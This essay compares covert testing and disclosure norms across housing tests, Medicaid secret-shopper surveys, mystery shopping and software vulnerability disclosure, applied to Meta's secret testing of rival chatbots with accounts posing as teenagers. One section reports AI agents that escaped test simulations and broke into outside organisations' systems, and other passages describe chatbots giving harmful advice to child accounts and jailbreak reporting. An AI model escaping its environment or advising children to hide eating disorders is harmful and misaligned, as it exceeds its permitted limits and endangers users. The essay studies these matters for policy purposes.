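American federal courts hear a lawsuit only if the person who brings it has suffered an injury. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court decided that Coleman met this requirement, even though she had expected a lie and would not have taken the apartment. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Court held that this gives everyone a right to truthful information, including people who ask only as a test. Willis had been told the truth, so he could not sue as a tester.

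*Havens* depends on the wording of the Fair Housing Act, so it gives little help to testers in fields where no law entitles everyone to a true answer. The Supreme Court has avoided extending it. In 2023 the Court took a case about a disabled woman who checked hotel websites without planning to stay, then dismissed it as moot without deciding whether she could sue. In 2024 it called *Havens* "an unusual case" when it rejected a claim by medical associations that had spent money opposing an abortion drug. Neither decision overruled *Havens*.

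No law gives Meta's contractors a comparable right to a safe reply from ChatGPT. In the AI disputes so far, the companies whose systems were targeted have filed the lawsuits.

### Who may pose as a tenant

HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program pays private non-profit organisations to test landlords. When HUD amended its rules in 2024, it said Congress had originally told it to write testing guidelines so that investigations would produce "credible and objective evidence". A 1992 law removed the permanent duty to have guidelines, but HUD kept rules for the testing it funds.

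The current rule is section 125.107 of the housing regulations, published online in eCFR's *Fair Housing Initiatives Program*. It was in force on 10 June 2026. Testers must have training or experience in testing. Testers, the organisations that run the tests, and those organisations' employees and agents may not:

- have an economic interest in the outcome of the test;
- be related to any party in the case;
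- have worked for or had another affiliation with the tested business within one year;
- be a licensed competitor of that business in the listing, rental, sale or financing of real estate.

The ban on economic interests does not take away anyone's right to recover damages for an injury, so a tester such as Coleman may win money from the landlord she tested. A landlord's lawyer could use that possibility against her, but without this exception the rule would conflict with *Havens*.

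Until 2024 the rule also barred people with certain criminal convictions from being testers. HUD removed that restriction, so a former prisoner can now test whether landlords treat applicants with criminal records fairly.

If the rule covered chatbots, its ban on competitors would exclude Meta from testing ChatGPT, and its one-year limit on past affiliations would exclude a tester who had recently left OpenAI. Whether AI testing should copy the ban on competitors is a separate question.

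Section 125.107 covers only tests that the programme funds. A group that tests landlords with private money does not have to follow it, although a landlord's lawyers would probably use a competitor's involvement to attack the group's evidence. In early 2025 HUD cancelled dozens of the programme's grants, and some of the affected organisations sued.

Section 125.107 contains no penalty of its own, but another section of the same regulations lets HUD suspend, end or recover a grant if an organisation breaks the reporting and record-keeping requirements. General federal grant rules also let agencies withhold money from recipients that break their grant conditions. The organisation therefore bears most of the consequences of a badly run test, and may lose its funding, its case or both.

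The rule does not require anyone to tell the landlord about the test. The organisation may pass the result to HUD, a state agency or a court. A landlord who discriminated learns of the test when a complaint arrives, but one who treated both testers alike may never learn of it.

### Callers who pose as patients

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many states pay private health plans to provide care, and each plan publishes a directory of its doctors. If many of those doctors have moved, left the plan or stopped taking new patients, the plan has a "ghost network". Machledt and Yiu (2025), writing for the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, cite a 2023 survey in which one in three Medicaid enrollees said a doctor they needed in their plan's network had no appointments available.

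A secret-shopper survey checks the directory by having callers pose as patients. In the method NHeLP (2024) outlined for advocates, surveyors draw a representative sample of doctors from the directory and write a script that anticipates the receptionist's questions. Callers then try to make an appointment and record what happens. States have used this method to expose serious gaps in their plans' networks.

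The 2024 federal rule will require such surveys every year. Its text in eCFR's *Network adequacy standards* (copy dated 4 June 2026) requires each state to hire an outside body to run them. That body may not be a managed care plan or part of the state's Medicaid agency, and it may not own, control or belong to a plan under survey. A rival health plan therefore can't do the testing.

These conditions concern ownership, so they would not exclude a firm that earns most of its income from one of the plans. A state worried about this would have to add a stricter condition to its own contract.

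The surveyors must check each sampled doctor's address and telephone number, and whether the doctor still belongs to the plan and accepts new patients. They must also measure waiting times for routine appointments, which are limited to 10 business days for outpatient mental health or addiction treatment and 15 for primary care or for obstetrics and gynaecology. Appointments by video or telephone count only if the doctor also sees the plan's patients in person.

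A Medicaid plan meets the waiting-time standard if the survey finds appointments within the limit at least 90 per cent of the time. The sample must be random and statistically valid, but the rule does not set its size, and a smaller sample makes it more likely that a plan below the standard will pass by chance. If a plan offers timely appointments 85 per cent of the time, a survey of 100 doctors will find a rate of 90 per cent or higher about one time in ten, while a survey of 500 almost never will.

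Under the rule, surveyors who find a directory error have three business days to send the state enough information to correct it, and the state has another three to pass that information to the plan. The plan can then correct the entry while the survey continues. It may also guess that surveyors are calling and warn its doctors, but because the sample is random, the plan will find it hard to predict whom they will call next.

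The six-day process for sending results to the plan doesn't cover waiting times. The state reports the full results to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, and must post them on its website within 30 calendar days of reporting them. Publication lets patients, advocates and doctors follow how each plan performs, according to NHeLP's *Secret Shopper Surveys*.

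No state has to run these surveys yet. The requirement takes effect in each state's first rating period (the period for which it sets its payments to plans) beginning on or after 9 July 2028. States whose rating periods start in January must begin in January 2029, while those whose periods start on 1 July have until July 2029, because 1 July 2028 is eight days before the cutoff.

The rule could still change before then. eCFR's *State Responsibilities*, a slightly later copy of the regulations, shows pending amendments to the part containing the survey rule, which may or may not affect the surveys. CMS has also postponed enforcing part of a separate 2024 Medicaid rule until the end of 2027, according to OPEN MINDS's *CMS Delays Enforcement of Medicaid HCBS Fee-for-Service Grievance Requirements*. But Legal 500's *Cutting Red Tape And Tightening Eligibility* (2026), a lawyers' summary of the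 deregulation CMS proposed in November 2026, mentions no change to the surveys.

The rule places its duties on the state and sets no penalty for a survey firm that breaks them. A state that finds its callers inventing results would have to rely on its contract with the firm.

### Visits to a competitor's shop

In mystery shopping, the commercial form of the same method, a trained person acts as a customer and reports on the service. *Competitor Mystery Shopping*, a paper from the mid-1990s, reported on a survey for Britain's Market Research Society. Just over two-thirds of the companies that replied used mystery shopping on themselves, on competitors or on both. The few guidelines at the time left room for "interpretation and manipulation", and the society wanted the survey to help it clarify its position.

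MRS (2011), the society's mystery-shopping guidelines, later gave competitor visits their own section. Companies that test their own shops must tell their staff in advance that mystery shoppers may come, without giving the date. A researcher can't arrange such a warning at a competitor, so the guidelines add protections for the competitor's employees. Binding rules forbid researchers to reveal who those employees are, photograph them, or record them on audio or video.

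The rest is advice that researchers should report only combined results, keep the visit as short as possible and waste no more of the competitor's resources than a normal enquiry would. They should not visit one shop or employee so often that they disrupt business. They should keep any paperwork for the competitor to a minimum and, ideally, buy something typical, such as petrol rather than a key ring at a petrol station.

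ESOMAR, an international association of market researchers, takes a similar approach in its guidelines *Mystery Shopping Studies* (2005). Researchers may visit a competitor only if they can assume that the visit will not substantially disadvantage the people they observe or those people's employer. ESOMAR gives the example of self-employed people, who may lose money while they talk to a false customer. A shopper who makes a booking must cancel it as quickly as possible. Clients may receive recordings only if the people recorded consent, so they effectively cannot receive recordings of a competitor's unsuspecting staff.

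Both associations also limit the use of results. ESOMAR forbids clients to use findings to discipline or disadvantage individuals, and it forbids studies designed to create a false impression of demand for a product. Under its rules, a study can't be called "mystery shopping research" if it uses personal data for purposes such as staff bonuses or training. Applied to AI, the same principle would stop a company from calling a project benchmarking if it also used the answers to train its model.

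Neither set of guidelines requires the client to inform the competitor afterwards or bars the client from using what it learned to win customers. MRS does say that the competitor must not suffer "any detrimental effect" from the exercise, but this probably refers to harm from the visit itself, since a literal reading would forbid almost any commercial use of the results. A researcher who follows these guidelines can therefore hide all six facts from the competitor, as Meta did in Cannes. The guidelines are the best support in any written code for Meta's claim that secretly comparing competitors is standard practice, although they come from a different industry.

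The guidelines offer less support for Meta's treatment of the testers. A binding MRS rule requires agencies to inform mystery shoppers fully about the implications of the work and protect them from any adverse ones. MRS guidance also forbids scenarios that ask shoppers to do anything illegal. Under the binding rule, an agency running Cannes would have had to explain the legal risks its contractors feared and protect them from those risks before they sent the first prompt.

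MRS's *Code of Conduct 2023* (2023), which replaced earlier versions, binds the society's members, its accredited companies and those they retain. The society can discipline or expel members who break the rules, and members must avoid confidentiality agreements that would stop them co-operating with its investigations. The code still requires all reasonable precautions against harm to participants, who may be organisations as well as people. A company that belongs to no such body and uses its own staff risks none of these penalties.

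MSPA Americas, the American trade association for mystery shopping, offers even less help with a complaint. Its *Code of Ethics* binds members to a code of conduct, but the association does not arbitrate or mediate disputes between them and refers them to professional mediators or the courts.

Companies can also be told in advance that secret visits take place. *Mystery shopping*, from RECC, a British consumer code for renewable energy companies, says that mystery shoppers inspect one in ten members each year. If RECC chose members at random, a company would have about a 41 per cent chance of at least one inspection in five years (1 − 0.9⁵). It could expect a mystery shopper eventually but wouldn't know which customer it was.

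### What each kind of tester hides

The table shows what the tested business can know in each field. The last column assumes that the researcher tells the competitor only what the guidelines require.

| Fact | Fair-housing test | Medicaid survey, once compulsory | Visit to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the programme | HUD's funding is public, but a landlord gets no individual notice | Public, because a regulation requires it | Hidden |
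| Tester's identity | Hidden until a complaint or lawsuit | Hidden during the call | Hidden |
| Timing | Hidden | Every year, on days unknown to the doctors | Hidden |
| Questions | Hidden among ordinary enquiries | Topics are public; callers sound like patients | Hidden among ordinary enquiries |
| Findings | Hidden unless the organisation uses them in a case or publishes them | Directory errors go to the plan within six business days; the state publishes the results | The client receives them and the competitor does not |
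| Use of findings | Enforcement of a public law | Checking plans against public standards | The client's business decisions, hidden from the competitor |

The purpose of a test affects how much is disclosed afterwards. Medicaid tests check whether plans deliver the care that the public pays for, so the findings go to people who can correct the plans. Mystery shopping visits to competitors serve a private client, and the guidelines for them mainly protect the employees who meet the shopper.

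### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

A chatbot test normally involves no employee to delay or identify, so the limits on the length of a visit and on recording staff would have little purpose. The test does use some of the target company's computing power, but a single prompt costs little.

If a tester posing as a teenager sets off a safety alert, a person may read the messages. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that can warn a parent when a linked teenager appears to be in serious distress, after trained staff review the case. That month Sam Altman also wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. A fake account has no real parent to reach, so a convincing test could take reviewers away from real children or even send the police to look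 for someone who does not exist.

The largest known round of Cannes ended before OpenAI introduced these controls, but the project continued until at least April 2026. There is no public evidence that a Cannes prompt set off an alert. ESOMAR's rule on bookings suggests a partial remedy. A tester who learns of an alert could immediately tell the company that no child is in danger, though this would expose the test account.

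An AI company can train its own model directly on the replies it collects from a rival's model, a practice called distillation. A mystery-shopping client can learn from a competitor's good service, but it can't copy a shop assistant's abilities directly from their answers. Mystery-shopping rules restrict recordings to protect employees, so they don't prevent distillation, the use of test results that AI companies fear most.

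A chatbot can also put more people at risk than an estate agent who lies to visitors, because it gives similar replies to millions of users. A chatbot that tells a tester posing as a 13-year-old how to hide an eating disorder will probably tell some real 13-year-olds too.

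## Telling another company what was found in its systems

A tester who poses as a 13-year-old and gets dangerous advice from a chatbot has found a problem that the chatbot's owner may have missed. Similarly, security researchers often find flaws in another company's software that only that company can repair, and that criminals may find too. The researchers usually practice coordinated disclosure, which means they report the flaw privately to the company before publishing it.

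### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for security flaws in widely used software, including software made by Google's competitors, without asking the companies first. Its researchers can study most of this software on their own machines, so they don't need dummy accounts. When they find a flaw, they send a technical description to the vendor (the company or open-source project responsible for the software) and warn that the details will become public in 90 days.

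The researchers had previously let vendors decide when to publish flaws for more than a decade, according to Google Project Zero (2019), which explains a policy the team has since updated. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. A vendor had little reason to hurry if it assumed that only it and the researcher knew about a flaw, but attackers often find the same flaws independently.

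Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (about 85 per cent) within Project Zero's 90-day deadline. They fixed another 238 in a grace period of up to 14 days, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a fix. These are Google's own figures, and they don't show how quickly vendors would have acted without a deadline.

Publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. Project Zero argued that anyone skilled enough to turn one of its reports into a reliable attack could usually have built a similar attack without the report. That argument is weaker now that AI models can do much of the skilled work.

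A fix also protects nobody until people install it. In 2021 Project Zero therefore began waiting another 30 days after a fix before publishing the details, according to team member Willis (2021). Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a fix on day 47 meant publication on day 77, and a fix on day 83 meant publication on day 113. A vendor that missed the deadline without a grace period got no extra time.

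Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026. It now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, and will shorten the deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the team's reasons. Attackers can use language models to find the same flaws and to work out a flaw from its fix, so a month of secrecy protects users less than it used to. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

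Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its disclosure deadline could expose unfixed flaws, make them neglect more serious reports from other people, or lead some of them to stop trying. Shortening it in stages partly addresses these concerns, but the security researcher Marcus Hutchins still expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

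### Announcing a report but not its contents

In July 2025 Google's Project Zero also began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of filing it. The notice gives the vendor, product, filing date and deadline, but no technical details. One entry on the list of notices records a report to Apple about part of its macOS operating system, filed on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Project Zero was still updating the list in November 2026.

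The notices are mainly for companies that build other firms' components into their products. A chip maker may have a fix ready long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to their customers. With an early notice, the phone makers know to ask for it. Willis (2025) accepted that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose products aren't built into other companies' products, but thought that the benefits of one consistent policy outweighed this.

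A company that tests a rival's chatbot could announce that it had reported a child-safety flaw on a certain date, so that parents and regulators could ask the rival what it had done about it. The announcement would leave out the prompts that trigger the flaw, so teenagers would not learn what to type. However, a company could use such notices to embarrass a rival with weak findings, because the public could not judge a finding until the company published its evidence. A firm deadline for publishing the evidence would limit that abuse.

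Google competes with many of the vendors that Project Zero reports to, as Meta does with the companies it tested. Project Zero says that normally only its own members and a few engineers working with them see a report before publication, and that it refuses other organisations' requests for early copies. When the flaw is in a Google product, the team says it follows the same procedure as an outsider would. Outsiders have to trust Google about this, but Google has at least said who sees the findings, whereas Meta has not said who received the answers from Cannes.

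### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI and Anthropic both use their models to search other people's software for flaws, and each has published rules for reporting them. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits it to reporting a flaw privately at first, after a security engineer has checked the finding, and sets no deadline. OpenAI usually publishes only if the vendor agrees, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor doesn't respond or act diligently, or if the public interest requires it. It may also inform government security agencies.

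OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expects its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix. Google and Anthropic have since drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from its policy, so a vendor that keeps responding could go months without knowing whether OpenAI will publish the flaw.

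Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets specific deadlines for sharing details of flaws. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or of high severity and after 45 days otherwise, or once a fix is out, if that is sooner. The deadline for earlier reports is 90 days. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a fix before publishing the full technical details.

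| | Project Zero | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Other companies' software, without permission | Open-source and commercial software | Open-source software; closed-source software only with authorisation |
| Deadline for publication | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | None | 90 days now; 30 or 45 for reports from January 2027 |
| Extra time after a fix | None since November 2026 | No set period | Generally 30 days before full details |
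| Flaws that attackers already use | 7 days | May publish without consent | 7 days |
| If the vendor doesn't reply | Publishes at the deadline | May publish or tell government agencies | From January 2027, aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days |

Anthropic's deadlines are targets, and it has missed some of them. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, pointed out that ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that were already past the deadline. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12 per cent. Many of the reports may have been recent, and volunteers maintain much open-source software, so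 the delays are understandable. Publishing thousands of unfixed flaws on schedule could do more harm than waiting.

Neither policy would clearly oblige the company that wrote it to tell a rival about a chatbot's dangerous advice. Anthropic's policy excludes closed-source products that it has no authorisation to test, so it would not cover a secret test of ChatGPT. OpenAI's covers flaws that the company comes across while using other companies' software, but the reports it describes concern problems such as memory corruption. In its earlier *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic did argue that model developers need a way to tell each other about significant risks and measures against them.

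Contracts can also stop people from passing on a warning. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives about 50 large companies and operators of critical systems access to a model that finds flaws. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic changed its terms to let these partners tell outsiders what they had found. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to the company that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others".

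### A standard report for flaws in AI models

Researchers who find a way around a model's safeguards have no safe and reliable way to tell the developer, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), written by specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy, proposes a system for such reports. Testers would fill in a standard form identifying the system and its version, the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the policy that the behaviour breaks. They would also estimate how serious and common the flaw is and whom it affects.

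The paper proposes that developers run programmes that accept reports on a wide range of flaws, including harmful behaviour as well as security holes, and offer researchers a safe harbour. It also calls for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. Sharing reports matters more for AI models than for most software because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats another's. A tester who tells only OpenAI about such a prompt may leave users of Gemini and Claude exposed.

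A shared system would have suited Cannes, since Meta's contractors tested three companies' chatbots on the same subjects and one report could have gone to all three. But a central collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals, so whoever ran it would have to protect it and decide which companies needed each report. Competitors might also send each other trivial complaints. The standard form would help developers filter these out, because it requires evidence they can check.

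Current reporting channels cover only some of these findings. OpenAI pays outsiders for reports of safety flaws but excludes general ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety. It may make exceptions, case by case, for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear, separate remedy. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is for security flaws, and the company directs concerns about the content of its models' replies to a different address.

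### Reporting a chatbot's advice to a 13-year-old

Suppose that Company A tests Company B's chatbot from an account with a birth date that makes the user 13. The tester writes that her parents have started watching her after meals, and asks how to keep them from noticing that she makes herself sick. The chatbot helps her. Company A repeats the question in 20 new conversations and gets harmful advice in six of them. Its report to Company B might contain the following:

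- The system: the app, the version of the model if the app displays it, the country, the dates and times, and the age on the account.
- The evidence: the complete conversations, including the 14 in which the chatbot answered safely.
- The expected behaviour: Company B's own published rule on how its chatbot treats minors, and a short account of a good reply, which would take the girl seriously and encourage her to talk to an adult or a doctor.
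- The frequency: 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 52 per cent.
- The people at risk: children with eating disorders, and possibly users of other chatbots, if Company A got similar replies elsewhere.
- The tester's interest: that Company A sells a competing chatbot, and what it will do with the replies.

Company A would send this report privately to Company B's safety team. If other chatbots had given similar advice, it would also send a matching report to each of their developers. When it published its findings, it could leave out the chatbot's tips and the exact wording of the question. Readers would still learn how often the chatbot failed and how Company B responded.

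A 90-day deadline seems too long for this flaw. Most software flaws hurt users only if an attacker finds them, but this one can hurt a child who asks a question. It is more like a flaw that attackers already use, for which Project Zero and Anthropic both set a seven-day deadline. Even a 90-day deadline would have made the Cannes findings public by 29 November 2025, seven months before WIRED's article, if Meta had reported the last results of its big round on 31 August.

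Seven days is enough to add a filter or a warning, but may be too short to retrain a model. Company B would probably then say it had fixed the problem, and Company A would have to decide whether to believe it.

### What counts as fixed

After fixing a typical software flaw, a programmer checks that the attack no longer works. A chatbot's replies vary, so a single safe reply proves very little. If Company A repeats its question 20 times after the fix and gets no harmful replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate 20 safe replies in a row would happen by luck about one time in twenty ((1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, Company A would need about 300 safe replies in a row.

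Even 300 safe replies cover only one question. The chatbot might still give the advice if the girl asked in French, said it was for a story, or raised the subject after an hour of conversation. Company B could also pass the test by making the chatbot refuse to discuss eating disorders at all, which would leave girls who want help without it. A later version of the model could bring the fault back, so a fix needs regular testing.

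The two companies would therefore have to agree on a measurement. They could define the flaw as a harmful reply to any of several hundred varied questions, set a maximum rate for such replies, and count how often the chatbot refuses someone asking for help. Company A should keep some of the questions to itself, as Gray Swan does with its benchmarks.

Software researchers have a milder version of this problem. Help Net Security reports that Project Zero and a vendor often exchanged several messages before agreeing whether a flaw was fixed, especially when the code ran on the vendor's own computers. Commercial chatbots run that way too. Under Project Zero's new policy, the team will still say whether it thinks a flaw has been fixed, but the publication date no longer depends on the answer. Setting the date in advance would avoid the same argument over chatbots, and the published report could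 give the failure rate before and after the vendor's change.

### When AI agents entered other companies' systems

In 2026 several developers had to tell outside organisations that the developers' AI agents had entered their systems during security tests that were supposed to stay inside simulations. These incidents were more serious than a flaw. The table gives the dates that are public.

| Developer or tester | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
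|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | The earliest in April | 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July but had not reached one organisation by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own discovery | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI, a company's website | No date reported | No date reported | No date reported | 4 August |
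| Meta, one company | No date reported | No date reported | No date reported | By early August |
| UK AISI, tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | July | No date reported | GitHub users by 4 August | 4 August |

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its three cases only because it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic sent the notices three days after the discovery and told the public three days later. That is quick by the standards of coordinated disclosure, but the earliest break-in had happened at least 88 days before the notices went out. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

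Hugging Face knew about the break-in to its systems before OpenAI did. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the attack, which Hugging Face announced on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI identified them as its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that OpenAI staff had dealt with an earlier escape from the test environment but missed another that began two days afterwards. With more careful monitoring, OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face.

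Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used the same testing contractor, Irregular, in the cases that did not involve Hugging Face. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reported on 4 August that Irregular had uncovered a similar case at OpenAI. Meta's case was public by the end of that week. The published dates don't show whether Anthropic's notice led to the other discoveries. Longpre and colleagues want findings like a fault at a shared contractor to reach every affected developer.

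### What the law required the developers to report

The incident-reporting laws in force that summer mainly required companies to inform governments. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in immediate danger. The break-ins caused no reported deaths or injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars of damage, so they fall outside most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls can qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That might cover what OpenAI's agents did, but probably not what Anthropic's did.

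The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Five days from Anthropic's discovery would have been 29 July. It is not publicly known whether either company filed a report, or whether the AI Office would have considered these incidents serious enough to require one. New York's 72-hour reporting rule was not yet in force.

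None of these laws clearly required a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's agents had entered its systems. Data breach laws generally don't either, because they place the duty to notify on whoever holds the data. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, an organisation normally has 72 hours to notify its regulator after it becomes aware of a breach of personal data. If it hasn't noticed the breach, it can't notify the regulator, and its customers won't know to change their passwords. By early August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it might have broken the law, but they were writing about the hacking itself and told the company to keep its records.

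## Should a company disclose that it tested a rival? The cases compared

No law or standard clearly required Meta to tell OpenAI, Google or Character.AI about Cannes, so the question is whether it had good enough reasons to do so anyway. Other testers have hidden some of the same facts, including in a test of Meta's own chatbots. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that these chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with accounts the Journal's testers had labelled as underage, according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Exposed* (2025). TechSpot reports that the Journal spent months on the tests.

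More recently, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and rated it an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. OpenAI made ChatGPT for Teens the default for users aged 13 to 17 in August 2026. ACCESS Newswire's *Safe on Social* (2026), a press release critical of OpenAI, summarises the results.

| Case | What the tester hid | From whom | For how long | What became public |
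|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Cannes project | All six facts, from the programme's existence to the use of its findings | OpenAI, Google, Character.AI | At least ten months | Some prompts, through WIRED; no scores |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's exchange | The exchange itself | The public | About two months | Both companies' methods and results |
| Pathway and OpenEvidence | That the user had no valid US doctor's number | OpenEvidence | Unknown; OpenEvidence objected in December 2024 | Eight messages, in a court filing |
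| Three Chinese developers and Claude | Allegedly, their identity and purpose | Anthropic | Unknown; Anthropic accused them in February 2026 | Anthropic's counts and one approximate prompt |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and ChatGPT | Identity, timing and questions | OpenAI | Until August 2025 | Method, results and sample conversations |
| The Wall Street Journal and Meta's chatbots | The testers' identity and ages | Meta | Months, until April 2025 | The newspaper's account of the conversations |
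| Common Sense Media and ChatGPT for Teens | Apparently, the testers' identity and ages | OpenAI | Until it published, by October 2026 | A rating and the main results |
| Artificial Analysis | Which accounts it uses | The laboratories it ranks | Indefinitely | Its rankings and the policy itself |
| CAISI and DeepSeek's models | The tests, which ran on CAISI's own computers | DeepSeek | Until September 2025 | Scores on 19 benchmarks |

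Most of these testers hid something while they worked. The campaigners, the newspaper and the US government office published their findings afterwards, but Meta had published nothing when WIRED called. The secrecy would have lasted longer than ten months if nobody had talked to a reporter.

### Findings that could protect someone

The main reason to tell a rival about a test is that somebody may get hurt if the rival doesn't find out. That argument has four premises:

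1. The test showed that the chatbot sometimes gives a child dangerous advice.
2. The company that runs the chatbot does not know this, or does not know how often it happens.
3. The company would reduce the danger if it knew.
4. Nobody else could reduce it as much.

Rumman Chowdhury criticised Meta's silence towards its rivals, but she does not make this argument explicitly in her published remarks. Canada's innovation ministry comes closer to making it, advising that developers may need an evaluator's detailed findings to make their products safer.

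Meta's behaviour supports the third premise. It called the Journal's testing "manipulative and unrepresentative" of how people use its chatbots, but said it had taken "additional measures" to make such conversations harder to provoke. So a company may act on findings even when it resents the method and the publicity.

The first premise is uncertain for Cannes because the scores are secret. If the rivals' chatbots answered nearly every child well, Meta had little to warn anyone about. The second premise is also uncertain for OpenAI, since the Center for Countering Digital Hate told it about ChatGPT's advice to 13-year-olds in August 2025. But the Center based its main figure on 1,200 responses, while Meta's contractors sent 45,000 prompts in one round. Meta's larger set of results might have shown OpenAI which subjects and phrasings caused most of the problems.

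Delay matters because a chatbot repeats its mistakes. If 10,000 children a month asked a chatbot how to hide an eating disorder and it helped 5 per cent of them, it would give 500 harmful replies a month, or 5,000 in the ten months between the end of the August round and WIRED's article. These numbers are invented, but even much smaller ones would justify an email to the rival's safety team.

This argument gives Meta a reason to report dangerous replies after a round, or straight away if the danger is urgent. It gives no reason to announce the round beforehand, because there is nothing to report yet.

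### What the answers were for

Meta denies that it trains its models on competitor benchmarking, but no one could check this without Meta's own records. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar problem for testers, who have to trust a developer's promise not to log their questions. They knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that would make this trust unnecessary.

Both sides therefore have good reason to doubt promises that only the other side can verify. Meta needed to keep records from the start and let someone other than a competitor inspect them. That doesn't mean it should have explained itself to OpenAI, since a letter repeating the denial would have been as hard to check as the original. Inspectors could learn from a good log that an engineer opened a spreadsheet, but not whether a clever reply in it influenced what she wrote a month later.

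Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini* quotes Chowdhury's charge that safety can become a cover for anticompetitive practices. This is another argument for disclosure. Rivals' answers have commercial value, and at least one rival's terms forbid customers to use its answers to build competing models. Those terms are very hard to enforce against a company that uses dummy accounts. If the company can also describe the project as safety work, few outsiders will ask whether it has a commercial purpose.

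Companies already learn from each other's products fairly openly. Google's contractors reportedly rewrote Bard's answers to match or beat ChatGPT's, and nobody needed to present this as child safety work. If Meta thinks that kind of learning is acceptable, it could have said whether it did the same. Honestly disclosing how it used the results does a company little harm unless that use breaks the rival's terms, in which case the rival has a legitimate interest in knowing. Meta could only have disclosed this after the test, but it could have set limits on use beforehand.

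### Invented children and safety staff

The third reason for disclosure is that a real child may have to wait while a reviewer reads an invented child's messages. This is an inference from how the products work, as none of the three target companies has publicly complained that Cannes wasted its safety staff's time.

Common Sense Media's tests suggest when this is likely to happen. Its testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, and held conversations lasting up to an hour about suicide, eating disorders and self-harm. None of the parents got an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before the parental controls were fully active, and that alerts take about three hours to switch on. A reviewer decides whether to send each alert, so reviewers may have read the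 conversations without sending one.

If alerts mostly depend on a pattern over time, a contractor who asked one question and left probably made little work for anyone, but one who used the same account for weeks could have made much more. The number of Cannes accounts is not public. If 300 contractors had used one account each in the August round, each account would have sent 150 prompts, some of them about suicide. OpenAI introduced its parental alerts only after that round.

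Advance notice would not have helped the reviewers, who still could not have told which children were invented. Meta could have told a rival about any alert it knew it had set off. After each round, it could also have sent each rival a list of its dummy accounts, so that the rival could remove them from its figures on how often teenagers raise suicide. Meta would then have needed new accounts for the next round, but these would have been easy to create with throwaway email addresses.

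### How much notice would spoil

The Volkswagen and Llama 4 cases suggest that a developer can prepare if it knows who is testing its model, or when. Bucknall and colleagues add that preparing would be easier for an AI developer than it was for Volkswagen, because an AI developer normally knows about every arranged test and controls the system throughout.

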